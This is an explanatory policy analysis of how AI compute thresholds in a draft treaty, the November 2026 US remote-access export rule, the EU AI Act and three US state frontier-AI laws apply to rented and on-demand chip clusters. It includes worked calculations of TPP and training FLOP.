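In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, published a draft treaty with a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as any group of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. The chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines total more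 than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to work together. Any one of these is enough, whereas the order required a cluster to meet all its conditions.

Under the treaty, three ordinary machines with eight H100s each would be a covered cluster if they were in the same building. So would practically every cloud pool of AI chips, however its network was partitioned. The treaty would also avoid the question of who possesses a cluster, because the duties fall on governments. Each government would have to ensure that all covered clusters in its territory were in declared facilities. It would also give an international body a register of the chips, including their serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days.

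On its own, a 90-day register could miss a one-day cluster, just as BIS's quarterly reports could. Scher and colleagues deal with this by forbidding certain clusters. Groups of up to 16 H100s can stay outside the declared facilities, but nobody may combine or network them into a larger group, or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Linking three undeclared sites with eight chips each for an afternoon would break the rules even if the cluster never appeared in the register.

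Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, and wait for approval. Scher and colleagues do not define a transfer, but they write about routes, custody and receipt, which suggests they mean physical movement. Reassigning a chip from one cloud customer to another probably would not count. If it did, the notice period would make it impossible to rent a cluster by the hour.

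The treaty's limits on training would restrict short rentals in any case. A training run of more than 10²² FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the facility before it started. The earlier example of 256 H100s for 48 hours comes to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, so a customer using that cluster to train one model for the full 48 hours would need approval for a run that can now start within minutes.

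The limit on capacity supports the limit on training by making a forbidden training run on an undeclared cluster very slow. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, which is right if the chips run at their full 16-bit rate. At that speed, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban training. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

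The four definitions cover very different numbers of chips:

| Definition | Capacity | Connection | Place | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 100 Gbit/s | One data centre | 25,000 to 101,000 |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity | Over 300 Gbit/s | No condition | 50,000 to 101,000 |
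| Export-control supercomputer | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 64-bit, or 2 × 10¹⁷ at 32-bit | Parts operate together | 41,600 cubic feet | 1,700 |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Over 16 H100s in speed or memory | Over 25 Gbit/s, or networked to work together | Same place, if not connected | 17 |

### Objections to the limits

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* objected to BIS's proposal to count compute, which it called "a poor measure of AI model risk". The center, part of a Washington think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued that some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless, while better models trained with less could be dangerous. It wanted BIS to base reporting on model performance and to keep adjusting the thresholds as AI changes. It noted that another part of the Commerce Department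 was already recommending that developers assess risk by testing capabilities.

The usual answer is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer limits based on capability, but that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and they call compute "an available proxy". Capability limits would cause the same problem for BIS's six-month plans, because a developer would have to predict its model's test results that far ahead. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter, followed by tests, addresses much of the objection.

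The answer to the center's criticism is even stronger for clusters. The criticism is about models, and the center mentions clusters only when describing the proposal. A cluster has no test results of its own, and the same machines can train a harmless model one week and a dangerous one the next. A government that wants to know who could train a large model has to measure the machines in some way.

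The center did note, however, that it is often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model, which many people may develop together. It did not extend the point to rented clusters, where it is similarly unclear who possesses the machines.

Fixed thresholds may also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and conclude that the size of cluster a government has to monitor falls at the same rate. BIS also expected to update its limits, but apparently by raising them. It thought that at most 15 companies exceeded them in 2024, and wrote that updates might keep that number from growing much as AI advanced.

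If the estimate is right, a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in October 2023 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ by October 2026 to cover clusters that could produce equally capable models in the same time. The company in the earlier example, with 5,000 rented H100s and 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would then be over the limit. A regulator could mostly ignore short rentals under the 10²⁰ limit, because few customers could find 100,000 chips to rent for a day, but under the lower limit it would need to decide whether a customer that has the chips for two weeks possesses them.

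## How does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 count rented compute?

US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' purchases of advanced AI chips since 2022, but until November 2026 those companies could apparently still rent the chips in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's separate treatment of renting to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

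In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not specify whether this included chips that a data centre bought to rent to a Chinese company. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. In NPR's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese firms.

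The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and BIS is collecting comments afterwards. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that serves certain foreign companies above a set limit. The limit is a combined total of 12 million TPP of computing capacity that the data centre supplies, or will supply, to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, or to others on their behalf. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of these countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. "Knowledge"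 includes being aware of a high probability.

BIS wants to keep these companies from using enough computing power to train or run advanced models, which it says could help them develop weapons, spy or carry out cyberattacks. The threshold therefore covers capacity for running models as well as training them. It does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, as the National Law Review points out. Section 744.24 would not cover a Chinese company that rented 5,000 H100s in Ohio, but if the company rented them in Malaysia, it would have access to 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold.

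### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP (peak rate times bit length) of all the covered chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A customer with 757 H100s is just under the threshold and one with 758 is just over it. For the B300, a newer NVIDIA chip with a TPP of about 54,000, the same calculation gives 223 chips. The National Law Review worked out rough figures for several products:

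| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in the revoked executive order. Customers can book some clusters online that exceed 12 million TPP. AWS's limit of 2,048 chips per organisation is well above the threshold, though a single Capacity Block of 512 H100s is below it. Together AI's on-demand limit is 256 chips, which is 4.1 million TPP with H100s but would be 13.8 million with B300s. Because the threshold is fixed, clusters with fewer chips will reach it as chips get faster.

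Lawyers often compare the threshold with an allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it. The allowance would have let suppliers send each end user a limited number of chips without a licence. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" because it is less than half that limit.

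The comparison is not very informative because the two numbers measure different things. The allowance covered shipments to destinations other than Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. It renewed each January, so a buyer could have accumulated 53.8 million TPP in two years. The new threshold concerns access by companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, wherever the chips are. The allowance did, however, specify the period over which to count.

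### Peak, average or total?

For rented chips, the period matters a great deal. Suppose a Chinese company rents H100s outside the United States for a fortnight, in one of three ways. It could rent 1,000 chips for six hours each day, getting the same ones every time. It could rent 500 for the first week and a different 500 for the second. Or it could keep 700 throughout. There are at least three ways to count its access:

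| Rental | Highest TPP at any moment | Average TPP over the fortnight | TPP of all the chips used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for six hours a day | 15.8 million | 4.0 million | 15.8 million |
| 500 H100s, then 500 others | 7.9 million | 7.9 million | 15.8 million |
| 700 H100s throughout | 11.1 million | 11.1 million | 11.1 million |

Only the rental of 700 chips gets the same result under every counting method. The daily rental exceeds the threshold at its peak but is far below it on average. The company that changes chips after a week exceeds the threshold only if the provider counts every chip the company has used.

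The rule's phrase "is providing or will provide access" does not specify a period or an average, and neither do law firms' summaries of the threshold. The threshold is most naturally read as applying at every moment, so a data centre crosses it as soon as covered companies have access to 758 H100s at once. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) seems to adopt this reading, since it describes the measure as "accessible computing power". Counting over a period would require a start date and an end date. Adding up all the chips used in that period would also produce odd results, because a provider could raise a customer's total just by moving the customer to different machines.

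If this reading is right, renting 758 H100s for an hour crosses the threshold, but renting 757 for a year does not. Whether the chips are busy also makes no difference, since TPP is a peak rate. The count is therefore close to allocated capacity, and Katten advises data centres to track the compute "allocated per customer group".

"Access" could also mean more than the chips a customer has at a given moment. For example, a customer might be using 500 H100s and have a quota of 1,000. Cloud providers do not promise that the other 500 will be available, so counting them would be hard to justify. But if the customer has reserved them for next Monday, the provider has agreed to supply them, and the words "will provide" seem to apply.

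### Which customers and data centres to add together

A data centre may also have several Chinese customers. If two unrelated companies rent 400 H100s each, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have access to 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether to add such customers together.

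The rule's wording leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides to each company or to all companies combined. Section 744.24 refers to "companies", which suggests a combined total. But BIS's introduction to the rule describes a significant volume of computing power provided "to or for an entity", which suggests counting each company separately. Law firms also interpret the threshold differently. Katten describes it as applying to what a data centre provides to "a" company, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have to measure TPP across their entire customer base.

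If a data centre counts each customer separately, it could rent 700 H100s to each of a hundred Chinese companies, 70,000 in total, without a licence. If it has to add them up, 758 customers with one H100 each would cross the threshold. Separate counts fit the government's purpose better in one respect, because unrelated companies with a few chips each are not training a large model together. But they also make the rule easier to evade, since a company could divide its order among affiliates. BIS expects data centres to check for indirect ownership and control, partly to prevent evasion "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A provider that wants to be safe will probably add all these customers' chips together until BIS clarifies the rule.

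The threshold also applies across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the definition as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Katten uses "or" instead of "and" in the list of activities. The difference could matter for two sites that only replicate each other's data, because they would be linked only if any one of the three activities is enough.

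The summaries of the definition don't mention a minimum network speed. A provider might pool its data centres in Frankfurt and Tokyo so that it can run customers' jobs in either. A Chinese company renting 400 H100s in each would then be over the threshold, even if the connection between them was too slow for the 800 chips to form a tightly coupled cluster.

The rule does not seem to treat unconnected data centres as linked, even if they have the same customer. A Chinese company that wanted 5,000 H100s could therefore rent about 714 from each of seven unconnected providers, none of which would cross the threshold. It would have trouble training one model across all the chips, but it could use them to run finished models or to train several smaller ones.

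### When a customer's order becomes a transfer

Export controls usually apply when goods move or change hands. BIS also applies them to chips already installed abroad by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. The change can require a licence even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator and that operator had no part in importing them.

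A routine order to a cloud provider can be such a change. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 5,000 H100s, and its only Chinese customer is using 700 of them. The customer orders another 100, which would give it access to 12.7 million TPP. The provider would need a licence before starting the new machines. On-demand clusters can start in minutes, but BIS reviews each application individually, so a provider probably could not wait for a licence each time. It could instead set a quota of 757 H100s for the customer across all its linked data centres. If unrelated customers have to share the limit, the provider would need a combined quota, and one Chinese customer's order could prevent another's from starting.

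If the provider supplies the extra chips anyway and the customer returns them two hours later, the data centre is back under the threshold. A supplier could then apparently send the data centre more chips without a licence under section 744.24, because the test concerns what the data centre is providing or will provide. But the provider would presumably still have made an unlicensed transfer, which its billing records could help show.

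The licence requirement also depends on the data centre, not on who will use the particular chips. Taken literally, once a data centre in Malaysia provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, a supplier needs a licence to send it any covered chips, even chips meant for a local hospital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves companies from Macau and the embargoed countries from the rest.

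Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are, and BIS expects them to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether those checks cover indirect ownership and control. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before proceeding. According to the National Law Review's summary of the rule, suppliers that ship without a licence must also tell recipients that a later change to a prohibited use requires authorisation.

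### The customer's customers

A Chinese company's access can count even if someone else rents the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the introduction to the rule extends section 744.24 to data centres that serve a non-Chinese customer if that customer trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to one. A data centre may therefore need to know what its customers do for their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks some companies will have to amend their contracts to get this information.

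The count is particularly hard when the customer in between serves many companies. An AI company in Singapore might run its chatbot on 2,000 H100s, with a Chinese firm accounting for 5% of the use. The whole cluster has 31.7 million TPP, and 5% of that is 1.6 million. The data centre would be far over the threshold if all the chips count as providing compute "for" the Chinese firm, and well under it if only the firm's share counts. Measuring the share would also again raise the question of what period to measure over, because the Chinese firm might use most of the cluster for a few minutes and none of it for the rest of the day.

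BIS exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products or content. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, software or other new content. The supplier has to report the customer and the aggregate TPP to BIS.

The exemption requires that a recommender system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such work. A Chinese retailer with 1,000 H100s could therefore lose the exemption by using the same chips to train a chatbot at night. To rely on it, the supplier would need to know what the customer is running as well as how many chips the customer has.

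### More than half of a data centre's compute

BIS also explained how it interprets its October 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It now says the control has always covered exports on behalf of a company that is the main remote user of a data centre's computing capacity, meaning one with "greater than 50 percent of total compute". The passage Holland & Knight quotes contains no period for measuring the 50% and no definition of "total compute".

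Suppose a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company for the first ten days of a 30-day month, and 300 to other customers for the whole month. During those ten days, the Chinese company has 60% of the installed chips and 67% of the rented ones. Over the month, it rents 6,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip rented for one day). That is 40% of the 15,000 chip-days the data centre rented out and 20% of the 30,000 it could have rented out. The company is therefore the main user during the first ten days but not over the month.

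Counting operations could change the answer again, because the Chinese company might use its chips more intensively than the others. "Total compute" could mean operations performed, but the phrase "data center computing capacity" in the same passage suggests capacity. BIS's wording does not rule out either reading. A period of a month or more seems sensible for testing who mainly uses a data centre, since otherwise a customer would qualify by being the only one using it for a single night.

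The 50% test has no minimum size in the wording that law firms quote, so it matters most for small data centres. A Chinese customer with 51 of a data centre's 100 H100s has only 0.8 million TPP but is over the 50% limit. In a data centre with 1,515 H100s, it takes 758 chips to fail either test. A single Chinese customer reaches the 50% limit first in a smaller data centre and the 12 million TPP threshold first in a larger one.

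BIS says the control has always had this meaning, so the test also applies to past exports. It advises companies to disclose past violations voluntarily. The National Law Review criticises BIS for applying the reading retroactively, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as "significant but contestable". If the claims hold, a supplier would have to establish whether it exported chips in 2024 on behalf of a Chinese company, and the answer could depend on whether that company's share is measured by the day or by the year.

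### The February 2027 deadline

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Those without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could make it harder for them to buy more chips.

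BIS does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to assume it means more than 12 million TPP. But if a data centre's Chinese customers come and go, it is unclear whether it was "already" providing that much. It might have rented 1,000 H100s to them for a weekend in October and none since. Whether it "wishes to continue" the service would then depend on whether it plans to accept another order of that size.

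The rule also seems inconsistent with its introduction on recommender systems. Katten notes that the rule exempts these systems but that, according to the introduction, operators serving them can continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. It advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the rule. BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the rule appears to extend its controls from chips to the service of renting them out. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it such powers, apparently because it thought the law had to change first.

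Congress has not passed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026, despite resistance from industry groups and foreign governments wary of such broad powers over an international service. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of the Senate version. The bill would also go further than the new rule in one way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes it as clarifying that export controls can cover some foreign access to computers in the United States, which section 744.24 leaves out.

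BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The structure of section 744.24 partly supports this, because the licence is for exporting or transferring chips, not for selling computing time. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. BIS's argument seems strongest for new shipments, where a supplier sends chips abroad and knows how the data centre will use them. It is weaker for chips that have been in the same data centre for years, where the supposed transfer is a customer starting more machines. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

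Government agencies may also have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of such a split.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Companies have to comply while BIS considers the comments. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how to add up TPP.

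## How do rules based on total training computation treat rented machines?

The EU's AI Act and laws in three US states count the operations used to train a model. The total is the same whether the developer owned the machines or rented them by the hour, and nobody has to decide what a cluster is or who has access to it. On-demand clusters therefore cause fewer problems under these laws than under the US remote-access rule. It is still hard to decide which operations count as training and when the developer can know the total.

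### The European threshold

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" extra duties to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

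The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines.

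Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results, but it must comply with the duties in the meantime. The Commission will not accept added safety measures as a reason to exempt a model. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

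The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as its usual sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A customer could reach this figure with a cluster booked online. Together AI rents up to 256 H100s on demand, and at 40% utilisation that many would take about 11 days and cost about $280,000.

### Calculating the total

Besides the hardware formula given earlier (chips × time × peak rate × utilisation), the Commission describes an architecture method, which multiplies the number of times the model processes a piece of training data by the operations needed each time. Developers can use either method, or another, if they document their assumptions and believe the result is within the permitted 30%. For many large language models this comes to roughly

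C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which makes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

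Neither method has a term for who owns the chips, how long any one cluster lasts or how fast its network is. Using 100,000 chips for a day therefore counts the same as using 1,000 chips for 100 days, if utilisation is equal.

Who owns the machines also does not affect who has the duties. They fall on the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. That company can be headquartered anywhere, and it remains responsible if it hires a contractor to do the training. The Act calls this company the "provider", a term that does not cover a cloud company that only rents out chips.

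Moving to new machines does not restart the count. The Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards, including later work by the developer or on its behalf, as part of the same model. A developer that saves a checkpoint, returns its cluster and continues training on another one has to add together the compute used on both.

### One model on three rented clusters

Suppose a company trains one model on three clusters in succession, each from a different cloud provider and each with different chips. It can apply the hardware formula to each rental and add up the results:

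| Cluster | Peak rate of one chip (dense 16-bit) | Time | Utilisation | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 A100s | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 30 days | 45% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5,000 H100s | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 28 days | 40% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2,000 B200s | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 30 days | 35% | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | | 88 days | | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

For the A100s, the calculation is 8,000 chips × 2.592 million seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.45. The model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on the 17th day of the third rental, on the cluster with the fewest chips. At that point, none of the three cloud providers has supplied half of the 10²⁵ FLOP.

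The company has to calculate the compute for each of the three periods separately. The Commission also lets developers with several kinds of chip use an average peak rate, but this works only if all the chips run for the whole time. If the company treated all 15,000 chips as running for 88 days, at the average peak rate and 40% utilisation, it would get 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times the correct total.

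The company can check its total with the architecture method, which doesn't require records of which chips it rented. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the formula also gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With a permitted error of 30%, the company's true total could be anywhere from about 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of the threshold. Another company could estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it had used 1.1 × 10²⁵, and its estimate would still be within the permitted error. Since the Commission compares the estimate with the threshold, that company would apparently not have to notify the Commission.

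### Notifying before the total is known

A developer has to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to keep monitoring compute if the estimate is below 10²⁵. The notification has to include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used.

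The AI Act's premise is that developers can estimate so early because training involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company that rents machines for a few weeks at a time may not allocate them upfront. If the company in the example had planned only the first two rentals, its estimate would have been 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would not have learned that the model would pass the threshold until it decided to rent the third cluster.

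Shorter rentals can delay the notice further. Suppose the company rents the B200s for two weeks, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, and then extends the rental because the model is still improving. Training crosses the threshold three days later. If the two-week notice period runs from the decision to extend, the company could notify the Commission on day 28 of a rental that ends up lasting 30 days, when training is almost over.

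The Commission partly guards against this by saying that a developer may have to notify it as soon as the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. A company that always meant to extend its rental should therefore have notified the Commission earlier, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that intention.

### The American threshold of 10²⁶

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the technology-law tracker Digital Policy Alert. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller,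 more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make good results more likely.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. A bill signed on 27 March 2026 rewrote it, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same threshold and wording on modifications as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

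Illinois followed with SB 315, which was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The version that the state's Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts the same modifications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law's thresholds closely follow those in the other two states. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring an independent audit, which in the Senate's version begins in 2028.

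In all three states, the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. In California, a smaller company that rents enough chips to train a frontier model has to publish basic information about the model when releasing it, but does not have to write a safety framework.

The original RAISE Act also set a cost threshold. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, the Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price but 40% utilisation, the training would take 70 million chip-hours and cost about $126 million. A model just over the operations threshold could therefore have been covered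 by the law or not, depending on the developer's prices and efficiency.

The 2026 rewrite removed the cost test from the definition of a frontier model. It also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

The location of a rented cluster may still matter in New York, because the Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company from elsewhere that rents machines in a New York data centre for one week of a training run has arguably developed the model partly in the state, even if it never offers the model there.

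### Which operations count as training?

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then lists several kinds that they need not count. The state laws are much shorter and do not mention most of these cases:

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
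| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected data | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly available synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose abilities the developer passes on to this one | Need not count | Not mentioned |

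Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the developer to count the computation used to generate all 100. But if the whole experiment fails and the developer discards everything, it doesn't have to count any of that computation. Keeping even a few samples could therefore add a large amount of computation to the total.

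The exception for public data could also produce different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its main training run and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private data. Its total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, over the European threshold. Read literally, the guidelines would let it reduce its total to 8 × 10²⁴ by publishing the data. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data, but that reason hardly applies to a company that generated the data itself.

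The last row of the table describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less computation of its own. The original RAISE Act separately covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but New York's new definition has no equivalent test.

The Commission does not address how to count training steps that are lost when a cloud provider takes back a spot machine. The developer may have to restart from its last checkpoint and repeat several hours of training. It pays for the lost steps, but they contributed nothing to the finished model, so under the Commission's general rule they probably do not count. The same goes for operations that a chip repeats to avoid storing intermediate results in memory. A total calculated from billing records could therefore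 be higher than the legal one, even if the developer knew its chips' utilisation exactly.

Heim and Koessler would avoid most of these problems by counting only the main training run, known as pre-training. They argue that the research linking computation to performance is about pre-training, and that developers fine-tune models too often to remeasure the total each time. They also say that fine-tuning adds little, usually about 1% of the pre-training computation and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

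That last argument dates from 2024 and would fail if developers now used a large share of their computation for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation. They propose testing the improved model and allowing for likely improvements when setting the threshold. Their counting method is easier to apply, but it would give developers a reason to move work from pre-training into later stages. The state laws at least remove that incentive by counting reinforcement learning in full.

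### When another company continues the training

The total is harder to assign when a company modifies someone else's model. The Commission generally treats that company as responsible for the resulting model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

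If three unrelated companies had each carried out one stage of the earlier example, the third would have added 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model already trained with 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is an increase of 53%, so the third company would become responsible. The Commission also says that a developer starting from existing parameters should include the computation used to train them, so the total would still be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

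A smaller final training stage could take a model over the European threshold without triggering notification. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds 10²⁵, but the second company added only 31% of the original compute and the first company's own model never reached the threshold. On these criteria neither company has to notify, although the Commission could still designate the model if it proved capable enough.

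California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model count computation from the original training run, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation. If one company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another added 5 × 10²⁵, the model would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company would on its own. The New York and Illinois texts define a person to include a group "acting in concert", so companies could count as one developer if they planned the stages together, but not if they never coordinated.

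### The developer's records

Under all these laws, the developer counts the computation. It knows which jobs belonged to which model, what utilisation each job reached and how much synthetic data it generated. A developer that notifies the European Commission provides an estimate and the method behind it. California's required public report covers details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but not the amount of computation. A developer that wrongly believes it is under the threshold may publish nothing, and others may not notice the mistake.

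Illinois's audits will not solve this, because only companies that already count as large frontier developers have to hire an auditor. California's legislature seems to have recognised the problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, and it must aim for definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training.

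Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers could check a developer's figure, but this works best when the developer uses only one provider. In the example of the three clusters, the providers would have to combine their records and confirm that all three rentals were for the same model.

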